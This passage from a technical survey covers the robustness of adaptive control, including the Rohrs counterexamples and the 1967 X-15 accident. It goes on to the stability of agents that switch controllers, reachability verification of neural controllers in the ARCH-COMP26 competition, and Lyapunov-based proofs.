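| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles into a steady oscillation, gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles, gain drifts, then unstable |

Two mechanisms cause the instability. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the oscillation that they should cancel. In the last two runs, the gain drifts as in the simple example. When the reference signal is zero, the update rule is the simple law applied to the measured output, and the slow-drift calculation predicts instability after about 800 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the part of the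 disturbance that remains at the output. Filtering the output or the error, as others had suggested, did not remove the problem.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive control algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The claim started a long argument. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic found errors in the original simulations, which led to the corrected version. When a journal printed the paper in 1985, the editor added a note about the discussion it had caused and invited a commentary from Karl Johan Åström. That year, two of the critics wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* with Åström (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). The counterexamples had shown that a guarantee proved for an ideal plant can fail completely under a small disturbance and a small modelling error, both of which every real robot has, but they had not ruled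 out adaptive control altogether.

### Four repairs and what they assume

The gain drifts because the law keeps adding up x² and never subtracts anything. Projection stops this by keeping the gain inside a fixed range. In the example with a delay of 0.1 seconds, a cap of 10 keeps k below the limit of 15.7 under any constant disturbance, but the controller can no longer stabilise a plant whose a exceeds 10. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a smooth form of projection to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants with a fully measured state. Their method helps remove restrictions on the plant's initial state. This matters because a large initial deviation can push an uncapped gain past its limit within a fraction of a second.

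Leakage adds a slow decay to the gain, so that dk/dt = γx² − σk. For γ = d = 1 and σ = 0.001, the gain settles at 10 instead of drifting. But the gain also decays when there is no disturbance. If the plant is unstable with a = 1, the controller then leaves the deviation at about 0.03 instead of bringing it to zero.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the deviation is small. If the controller ignores deviations below 0.1, the gain again stops at 10, but an error of that size can remain. Both leakage and the dead zone rely on a bound on the disturbance. If d were 2 instead of 1, the gain would rise to 15.9 with leakage and to 20 with the dead zone, so the loop would become unstable in either case.

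Persistent excitation means that the robot's commands keep varying enough to reveal the parameters it is estimating. It helps controllers that estimate the plant, such as the shelf robot's, which measures its wheel response g. If a bump can shift the robot by 1 centimetre, the estimate can be off by up to 0.02 after a 50-centimetre move, but by up to 1 after a 1-centimetre move. The robot may therefore have to move more than its task requires. The variation must also have suitable frequencies. In the first run in the table, a reference signal at 16.1 radians per second excited the dynamics that the model had left out.

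All these repairs require some of the prior knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace. The engineer has to specify a range for the gain, a bound on the disturbance or a range of safe frequencies.

### The X-15 accident

Adaptive control had already played a part in a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously. The third X-15 had an adaptive system called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the gain until the loop was about to oscillate, then held it there by monitoring the size of the oscillation. Over 65 flights, this gave nearly the same response in almost all aerodynamic conditions, without accurate aerodynamic data. In the same report, a pilot rated the aircraft vastly superior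 to the fixed-gain versions outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

The gain was often wrong, though. The system monitored only a narrow band of frequencies, and Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* how other signals interfered with it. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contained some of the same frequencies and drove the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, making the gain rise too high.

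Both errors occurred on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment sent electrical noise through the aircraft, and the noise drove the gains down. Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rockets. The system switched them off when the average gain fell to 60% and switched them on again only when it reached 90%. The rockets were therefore off most of the time above the atmosphere, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, had no indicator that showed this.

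Adams switched to manual rocket control. He apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways and it entered a spin. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation masked the oscillation signal, so the gains climbed to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air, where the gains should have dropped. Instead, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

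Barshi and colleagues conclude that the adaptive system induced this oscillation and that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. They also point to managers who had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and to ground controllers who saw signs of trouble and did not abort. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96, as he was supposed to do when he took manual control. Thompson and Welsh also put only part of the blame on the adaptive concept, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular failure. They still fault the concept because the system was supposed to work despite such practical limits. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) report in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that this was the only aerospace accident up to then to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive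 flight control.

The X-15's gain rose within seconds, rather than drifting as in Rohrs's examples, because a signal that should have kept it low had disappeared. But in both cases, the adaptation rule used a signal as information about the plant when the signal came from somewhere else.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the circumstances of the X-15 accident in a detailed simulation and proposed a provably stable design. NASA also changed how it uses adaptation. Its Space Launch System rocket uses a fixed controller with an added adaptive part, which strengthens the response when tracking errors are large and weakens it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA (2015) describes this part as simple, predictable and tied directly to classical stability margins. In 2013, engineers tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100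 simulated rocket trajectories. Jeb Orr, who worked on the accident review, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the X-15's oscillation, which an older pencil-and-paper method predicts.

### Learned policies that adapt

Some learned policies adapt without changing any weights. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, trains a walking policy in simulations with varying friction, loads and motor strength. The policy receives a compressed description of these conditions. A second network learns to estimate this description from the robot's recent movements and commands, and the policy uses the estimate instead on the real robot.

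Mathematically, this is still one fixed controller with a memory. Its estimate depends only on a short window of recent data, so it cannot accumulate small errors for hours as k did. But the training does not provide a stability proof. Outside the simulated range the estimate may be meaningless, and an unfamiliar event can produce the same readings as a familiar one. For example, the network may estimate a heavy load when someone is holding the robot's leg.

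Neural-Fly, a 2022 controller for drones in strong wind, is closer to classical adaptive control. A network trained in advance supplies functions that describe aerodynamic forces, and during flight an adaptive law with leakage adjusts only the coefficients that multiply them. Since the unknown coefficients enter linearly, a Lyapunov argument like the one above applies, with the network's remaining error acting as a disturbance. The tracking error therefore shrinks to within a bound instead of to zero, and that bound depends on how well the network's functions fit the wind the drone meets.

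### Agents that switch strategies and tools

A newer kind of robot software lets a large model choose among skills and tools and revise its plan when something goes wrong. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that current demonstrations mostly use limited sets of tasks and skills, short deployments or controlled environments. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) classify these agents by what they may change while they run, because each kind of change produces different dynamics.

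| What the agent may change | Example | Resulting dynamics | Condition for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a fixed policy | fixed | the policy stabilises the plant |
| Parameters and memory | an estimate of wheel slip | time-varying | parameters change slowly |
| The choice of controller or tool | calling a path planner when errors grow | switched, with decision delays | enough time between switches |
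| The connections between components | adding a state estimator | hybrid (continuous motion with sudden jumps) | enough time between reconfigurations |
| Its own goals | replanning a mission | hybrid, with changing objectives | all of these together |

Switching between controllers, like the alternating errors in the previous section, can destabilise a robot even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose a robot pushes a cart towards a target on a nearly frictionless floor, where x is the cart's position relative to the target and v is its velocity. A gentle controller sets the acceleration to −x − 0.1v, and a firm one sets it to −4x − 0.1v. Each acts like a lightly damped spring, so under either one alone the cart swings back and forth around the target and gradually comes to rest.

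An agent might use the gentle controller whenever the cart moves away from the target and the firm one whenever it moves back. The weak spring then lets the cart travel far out, and the strong spring pulls it back with more energy than it had on the way out. The cart passes the target about 1.78 times as fast as on the previous pass, so after ten passes, or 23 seconds, its speed has grown more than 300-fold. The rule may look sensible at every moment, since it avoids harsh braking and brings the cart back quickly.

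The two stability proofs do not combine because they use different energy functions. At the far end of each swing, the switch to the stronger spring multiplies the stored energy by four. Damping removes about 10% of the energy per second, so it takes roughly 14 seconds (ln 4 divided by 0.1) to offset one such jump, but the agent switches every 1.2 seconds on average.

Eslami and Yu turn this into a general condition. Let λ be the rate at which each controller's Lyapunov function decays when nothing else changes, ν the largest factor by which a switch can increase it, and τ the average time between switches. With adaptation at rate ρ and a total delay of T, the loop is stable if

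λ > L·ρ + β·T + (ln ν)/τ

where L and β measure how sensitive the loop is to adaptation and delay. Their full version has further terms for changing goals and reconnecting components. Adaptation, delay and switching all draw on the same margin, so an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often.

In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, λ is 0.609, ν is 2.2 and β is 2.5. Without adaptation or delay, the condition requires about 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated loop became unstable near that value (the paper gives both 1.2 and 1.35 seconds). With slow adaptation, a 0.03-second delay and 4 seconds between switches, the margin was 0.217 and the state converged. With fast adaptation, a 0.2-second delay and 0.4 seconds between switches, the margin was −4.66 and the state diverged. These two cases are too far apart to show how sharp the condition is. They estimated λ from the eigenvalues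 of the two modes instead of deriving it from Lyapunov functions, so the simulations illustrate the theorem without certifying the example.

In this example, the 127-millisecond delay measured on a robot running π0.5 would use more than half of the margin, and a 0.3-second tool call would use all of it. The loop might still be stable, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

Engineers can enforce a minimum time between switches with hysteresis. The agent computes a score and changes controller only when the score passes +h or −h. If the score changes by at most M per second, any two switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. This works for a smoothly changing quantity such as a tracking error. A language model's choice of tool has no obvious bound M, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify for such models. A timer that blocks switching for a fixed period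 works without this bound, but it must not block an emergency stop.

### What a proof loses when the weights change

When developers update the policy's weights during deployment, the Lyapunov decrease, the margins and the certified region are no longer guaranteed, because they depend on the old policy. Facts about the plant, such as its equations and the bound on disturbances, remain valid. Measured camera errors may not, because the robot's views depend on its policy. This is one reason to retest after an update.

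A small update to the policy does not necessarily invalidate the whole stability proof. In the previous section's example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the policy u = −0.7x halves the deviation at each step. If an update changes the command by at most ε·|x|, the next deviation is at most (0.5 + ε)·|x|, so the loop remains stable for any ε below 0.5. If the update can also shift the command by a fixed amount c near the target, the deviation may not shrink to zero. With ε = 0, the proof guarantees only that it ends up within 2c. The update can be treated as one more model error, but the proof needs a bound ε that is established over the whole region in which the robot operates. Limiting how far the weights move, or how much the outputs change on average over the training data, does not provide that bound.

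The timing of an update matters too. If the new policy's certified region is smaller than the old policy's, the robot may be outside it when the new weights take effect, even though both policies have valid proofs. Frequent updates also amount to switching between controllers. With nightly updates, the effects of each change have plenty of time to die out before the next, but with several updates per second they may not.

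Computing a new certificate after every update is feasible only when updates are slow, since the pendulum network with 8 hidden units in the previous section took almost two hours to certify. A faster alternative is to decide in advance which parameters may change, how far and how quickly, and to prove stability for every permitted combination. Projection can then keep the updates inside the proven range, but this limits what the robot can learn.

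Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, apply a similar division of labour to a simulated care robot. The robot has to learn its drive's gyroscopic effect while operating, because its makers have not fully measured it. A controller based on a physical model chooses the robot's movements, and learning supports that controller. Kungurtsev and colleagues argue that statistical learning alone cannot give comprehensive guarantees, because catastrophic events are too rare to provide enough data. But if the robot revises the physical model as it learns, a proof based on the old model holds only if the engineer allowed for the revision in advance.

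## Computing every state the robot can reach

Reachability analysis bounds where the robot will be after each step, for a whole range of starting states at once, given a fixed policy and a plant with known equations. It usually covers a limited time, such as the next five seconds, and can directly check requirements such as "never touch the shelf" and "arrive within seven steps".

Suppose the shelf robot starts between 1.8 and 2.2 metres from its stopping point, with the same bounds on camera error (2 centimetres) and disturbances (1 centimetre per step) as before. The program first bounds the policy's output over all these states. The observed distance lies between 1.78 and 2.22 metres, so the command lies between 0.89 and 1.11 metres. The program then passes the states and commands through the plant's equation, which leaves the robot between 0.88 and 1.12 metres away. Repeating both calculations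 from this new range gives 0.42 to 0.58 metres after two steps and −0.026 to 0.057 after seven. Finally, the program checks the ranges against the requirements. None of the ranges contains −0.5, where the shelf stands, and the seventh lies within 6 centimetres of the stopping point.

A real robot moves between time steps, so tools for continuous motion also bound the states in between. Otherwise a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle without the program detecting it.

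### Verified, falsified and unknown

The reachable set contains every state that the loop can reach from the starting set. In most systems it is too complicated to compute exactly, so programs compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no forbidden states, the robot cannot enter one, and the result is "verified". To verify that the robot reaches the goal, a program must show that the over-approximation lies entirely inside the goal at some step.

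If the over-approximation overlaps the forbidden set, the robot may be unsafe, or the overlap may contain only states the robot can never reach, so the result is "unknown". To report "falsified", a program needs one concrete run that breaks the requirement.

Verifiers therefore often look for such a run first, because finding one makes the proof attempt pointless. α,β-CROWN, the program that certified the pendulum controllers described earlier, begins with a large batch of candidate states. It moves each candidate toward a violation, and tries to prove the property only if none of them violates it (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). During the proof, it searches again in smaller regions, where violations may be easier to find. Other falsifiers use random search or reinforcement learning.

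### How a bound can explode

The shelf robot's range shrank because the calculation used the link between distance and command, since a robot that is farther away also drives farther. The same loop in a slightly different form shows what happens without this link:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 · u(t), u(t) = −x(t)

If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves at every step and is about ±0.001 after ten steps. Suppose a program bounds x and u separately. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the program has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, a combination that the policy never produces. The bound on the next state is then 1.5 instead of 0.5. Each further step multiplies the bound by 1.5, so it reaches 57.7 after ten steps even though the loop is stable.

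Splitting the starting range into small pieces helps, but the amount of computation grows quickly. In this example, the program needs 58 pieces to show that x is still between −1 and 1 after ten steps, and more than 3,300 pieces for twenty steps. With four state variables, each split into 58 pieces, it would have to track about 11 million pieces.

Bounds can also grow because of the shape of the sets. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If a program replaces the set with such a box at every step, the box is 16 times as wide as the true square after eight steps, even though the square has returned to its starting position. This is called the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues give it as one reason early methods for neural controllers produced loose results.

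### Keeping the action linked to the state

Linear bound propagation encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the state instead of between two numbers. Suppose a small network computes the policy above as u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals −x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. The command therefore lies between −x − 0.5 and −x + 0.5. Substituting these lines into the plant's equation gives a next state between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so the bound is 0.75. The lines preserve most of u's dependence on x, and the bound now shrinks at every step.

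The remaining error comes from replacing each bent ReLU curve with straight lines. If the program splits the range at zero, each ReLU is a straight line on each half, and the bounds become exact.

| Method | Bound on the size of x after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and u | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear bounds, one split at zero | 0.5 | 0.001 |
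| True value | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Branch-and-bound automates the splitting. The program computes bounds for the whole region, sets aside the pieces it can already verify, and splits only the others. It can split the range of a state or the input range of a single neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one pass of linear bounds takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. In principle, enough splitting gives bounds as tight as the proof requires, but the program often reaches its time limit first.

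Other methods represent sets in a way that keeps the link. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, x = c and u = −c share the same coefficient c, so the next state is 0.5c, which is exact. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of coefficients, so they can describe curved sets. A Taylor model writes the later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error, which suits plants with curved motion.

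Exact sets are also possible for ReLU networks when the plant has a suitable form. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, to represent whether each ReLU is on or off. The method covers recurrent networks, which have a memory, but it assumes that another recurrent network describes the plant. Each added on-off coefficient can double the number of cases, so users can limit how many coefficients the method uses. It then represents exactly the ReLUs that would cause the largest errors and encloses the others in triangles.

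### Working backwards from the forbidden states

A program can also start from the forbidden states and calculate which earlier states lead there. If deviations larger than 10 are forbidden for the earlier plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with motor limit |u| ≤ 1, then no command can keep the next deviation within 10 once the current one exceeds 9.17. Above 8.47, no two commands can prevent a violation within two steps. With more steps, this threshold approaches 5, the largest deviation that the motor can keep from growing, so a deviation of 6 eventually leads to a violation whatever the commands.

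Hamilton-Jacobi reachability generalises this calculation to a game between a controller that tries to stay safe and a disturbance that tries to prevent it. In discrete time, the value of a state is

V(x) = min{ d(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

where d(x) is the distance to the forbidden set, counted as negative inside it. V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur if both sides play perfectly, so every state with a positive value can remain safe forever. If a disturbance of up to 0.2 acts on the plant above, the limit falls from 5 to 4. In continuous time, the same principle becomes a differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi.

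The result covers every state and the worst possible disturbance, and it identifies the states from which some policy can keep the robot safe. The standard method computes V on a grid. With 100 points per state variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables, a trillion for six, and 10²⁴ for twelve. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that instead train a neural network to approximate V, some of which do not require the plant's equations. These methods scale much better, but a small error near V = 0 can make an unsafe state look safe, so the trained network does not by itself prove safety.

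### The 2026 competition

Developers of reachability tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks with neural controllers, all run on the same type of server. The plants had up to twelve state variables, and the tools had to cover time spans of 0.4 to 40 seconds. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

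CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, uses linear bounds and simple sets that a graphics processor can handle quickly. The table shows selected results, with computing times in seconds. A dash means that a tool reported no result.

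| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Airplane | 12 | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
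| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | verified, 67 | verified, 825 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | verified on a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | – | – |

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. CORA's proof that the following car keeps a safe distance holds for every starting state in the set, but covers only the next five seconds.

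The quadrotor starts level, with each position coordinate within 0.4 metres of the origin and each velocity component within 0.4 metres per second of zero. It must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove this, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank every starting range to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original six-dimensional volume. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, far too many for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, but these tools follow one controller from one small starting set instead of computing a value for every state.

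The airplane controller violated its specification within 0.7 seconds when JuliaReach started it from the highest value in every starting range. Ordinary simulations contain rounding and integration errors, so CORA and JuliaReach also compute rigorous bounds on the failing run before reporting a violation.

The single pendulum has two different results because the tools analysed different loops. The benchmark's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, but immrax can only analyse controllers that update continuously. With continuous updates, a pendulum that started at the edge of the starting set did not reach the required range in time. Both results can be correct, but only the one for held commands applies to the benchmark as written.

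A person's behaviour can also change the result. In an aircraft benchmark, a plane descends towards another about 130 feet below it, and a network tells the pilot to climb or descend. With an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified that the planes stay at least 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the planes closest. The original requirement covers every permitted choice, but the tools checked only these two patterns.

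### Why two small plants are still hard

Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and nearly linear motion, yet no tool verified it for the full set of starting states. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that decreases as it approaches its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of positions CORA computed grew uncontrollably within the 40 seconds analyzed.

The curved shape of the speed limit, which Sasaki and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's set of positions grew explosively before CORA could compare it with the limit. The starting set is another likely reason. Its fastest spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403, so even a tiny overestimate of the starting speed makes the proof fail. JuliaReach verified the benchmark after its developers halved the range of starting velocities,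 which raises this gap from 0.007 to about 0.2 metres per second.

The cart-pole benchmark is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 decisions, and each can add error to the bound. The pole must also end up within a thousandth of a radian of upright. CORA verified this only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

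These proof failures do not show that either controller is unsafe. The tools' results on the twelve benchmarks hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. The most notable progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The competition's navigation benchmark compares two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A simple robot with four state variables has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The first controller learned from individual states through ordinary reinforcement learning. The second learned from whole sets of states, and the training algorithm penalised it when its output varied too much across a set.

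CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the ordinary controller and 22 for the set-trained one, and had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the first but only 25 for the second. JuliaReach verified only the set-trained controller, in 7.6 seconds, and immrax also reported a proof only for that controller. The plant and the network's size are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the network learned. If a network's output changes little across a set of states, the bounds on that output are tight.

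This result comes from one pair of controllers on one task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. The label "robust" is also not evidence that a controller will pass verification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations by the "more robust" controller, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the "less robust" one. However, the "more robust" controller had to stay within narrower limits.

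### CLIPPER

CORA tracks the network and the plant in a single representation, which preserves the dependence between them but takes a lot of computation for large systems. CROWN-Reach analyses them separately, which makes the network analysis faster but can lose some of that dependence. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program intended to combine the advantages of both. CLIPPER treats the entire run as one large network, with the plant's equations as extra nodes that have their own linear bounds. Branch-and-bound can then split a neuron, the starting set, or the range of a state partway through the run.

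On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces in each case, splitting later states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% more computing time.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition. It solved 10, while CORA solved 8 and immrax solved 7. "Solved" includes four tasks whose requirement does not hold, where the program only had to compute the reachable sets. Among the other eight tasks, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. Quadrotor and docking remained unknown. CLIPPER was often much faster, taking 0.5 seconds on cruise control compared with 60 for CORA. CORA was faster on both navigation tasks because its zonotopes can turn with the robot, while CLIPPER's upright boxes are subject to the wrapping effect.

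These results do not contradict CORA's quadrotor proof in the competition, because CLIPPER works with a simplified plant that moves in discrete steps. This simplification can change the result. In one benchmark, a cart swings on a spring without friction, and a rotating weight has to steer it into a goal region. The competition tools verified two of the benchmark's controllers in continuous time, but both fail in the discrete version. With steps of half a second, the simplified equations make the spring's swing grow by 12% per step, so it triples in five seconds when it should stay constant.

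### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof is useful because it shows when and where the computed set enters the forbidden region. The repair often has to change an action earlier than the last one before that point, because a car that is already too close and too fast will crash even if it brakes fully.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates this search in a program called ReachECO. When a set of states fails the safety check, the program tries other actions there. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action after which the robot can stay safe through the point of failure. It also records states from which a violation is unavoidable, like the deviations above 5 in the earlier example, and treats them as forbidden from then on. A solver then looks for one controller that satisfies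 all the repairs, and the program repeats the verification on that controller.

The method applies only to controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and take one fixed action in each cell. This makes the reachable states much easier to compute, because the program looks up the action instead of bounding a neural network's output. A repair can also change one cell without affecting any other, which retraining a network cannot ensure.

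In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each, without knowing in advance which states could not be made safe. The average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The proofs cover unlimited time because once a newly computed set of reachable states lies entirely inside the previous one, no later step can add new states. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with a reward for safe behaviour, and none of these networks was safe in every test run.

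ReachECO also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, over more than 850 steps and from a larger starting region than the competition's. The controller that needed the most changes had been safe in only 76% of test runs, and the repair altered 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Each controller took between 15 minutes and about an hour. This success makes it less likely that the docking plant or its speed limit is the main obstacle and suggests that the choice of controller matters a great deal. But all three tasks had few state variables, and a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

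In a third task, a simulated car avoided all obstacles in 1,000 test runs, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. The test runs had almost never entered some of these cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the tests missed, or the over-approximation may have included states that the car could never reach. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, but the repair removed the problem in either case.

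### The distance to vision-language-action models

The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 parameters and takes twelve numbers as input. A VLA with 3 billion parameters is more than 300,000 times larger, and a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers.

Part of this gap is computational, because the bounds can lose accuracy at every layer and each additional input adds a direction in which a program may have to split. The type of network is less of an obstacle than it used to be. α,β-CROWN already supports the operations that make up a transformer, the kind of network on which VLAs are built, although its bounds may not be tight through dozens of layers. Manganaris and colleagues report that work on verifying transformers has begun, but most tools still target small or moderately deep networks of simpler types. Many VLAs also produce actions by refining random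 noise in several passes. A worst-case proof would have to cover every possible noise value and carry the bounds through the network once per pass. Action chunks help a little, because a ten-second run with a new chunk every half second needs only 20 decisions, compared with 500 for the cart-pole.

Faster computers and better bounds would reduce these problems, but they cannot eliminate "unknown" answers. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a hand making and breaking contact. No program can therefore settle every such case, however long it runs, although it may settle many of them.

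Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. Equations for the plant may not match the real machine, and for an unfamiliar kitchen there are no equations, a problem that robust control shares. Without an equation for the camera image, a verifier can still take one photograph and let every pixel vary slightly. But almost all the resulting images differ from the photograph only by meaningless noise, and the set usually omits the view the robot would have after moving 10 centimetres to the left. The verifier also has no requirement to check, because an instruction such as "tidy the table" does not define a set of forbidden states or a goal set.

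A falsifier searches for failures using only a simulator and a rule for recognising them, so it can test a VLA of any size without bounding the VLA's output. "Falsified" is therefore the only one of the three possible answers currently available for a complete VLA, and it applies to the simulated robot.

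## Stability proofs, safety proofs and filters on unsafe actions

A reachability tool follows a set of states forward in steps, so its bounds can loosen at every step, and its proof usually covers only a limited time. Engineers can avoid both problems by finding one function of the state that changes in the right direction at each step. Finding this function is the hard part, but they then have to check only a single step from each state in a region, and the conclusion holds for any number of steps.

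### Stability within a region

To prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, engineers check that

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x(t))

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the state approaches the target.

This condition rarely holds everywhere. For example, the policy for the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) might command −0.7x, cut off at the motor limit |u| ≤ 1. With V = x², a deviation of 4 shrinks to 3.8, which lowers V by almost 10%, but a deviation of 5.5 grows to 5.6, which raises V. A verifier asked to prove the decrease for every deviation up to 6 will return a counterexample such as 5.5. Retraining cannot remove it, because no permitted command keeps a deviation above 5 from growing.

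The engineer therefore has to make a weaker claim, for example one covering only the states where V is below ρ = 16, which are the deviations below 4. If the region is defined by a level of V, the next state also lies in it whenever V falls, whereas in an arbitrary box, V could fall while the state leaves the box. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes, however, so Li and colleagues restate the condition for a box around the region. The new condition is that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required factor and the next state is still in the box. With κ = 0.09, the example meets this condition on the box from −6 to 6.

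Close to the target, both V and its decrease are almost zero, so even a tiny error in the verifier's bounds can prevent it from confirming the decrease. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that the robot enters this region and stays there. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) also covers this region, with a separate proof that approximates the plant with linear equations and establishes stability by convex optimisation.

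### Networks that propose the function

For a pendulum, an engineer can often derive V from the physical energy. For more complicated plants, a neural network can represent V, and an algorithm can train it together with the policy. The algorithm samples states from the region and penalises both networks wherever the Lyapunov condition fails. A verifier then searches the whole region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that state to the training data and trains again. If it proves that none exists, the stability proof is complete. The training needs no guarantee because the proof depends only on this final check.

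Hu and colleagues use this method for plants whose equations are only partly known. The engineer lists terms that might appear in the equations, such as a speed or the sine of an angle, and measurements determine their coefficients. If the measurements contain errors, the condition has to hold for every set of coefficients that fits the data. The proof does not apply to the real machine if the machine has a kind of friction that the engineer left off the list. The policy's last layer keeps its commands within the motor limits.

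Certified plants remain small. The pendulum and the quadrotor described earlier have only two and ten state variables.

### Safety and the braking distance

For a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set, the condition in continuous time is

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

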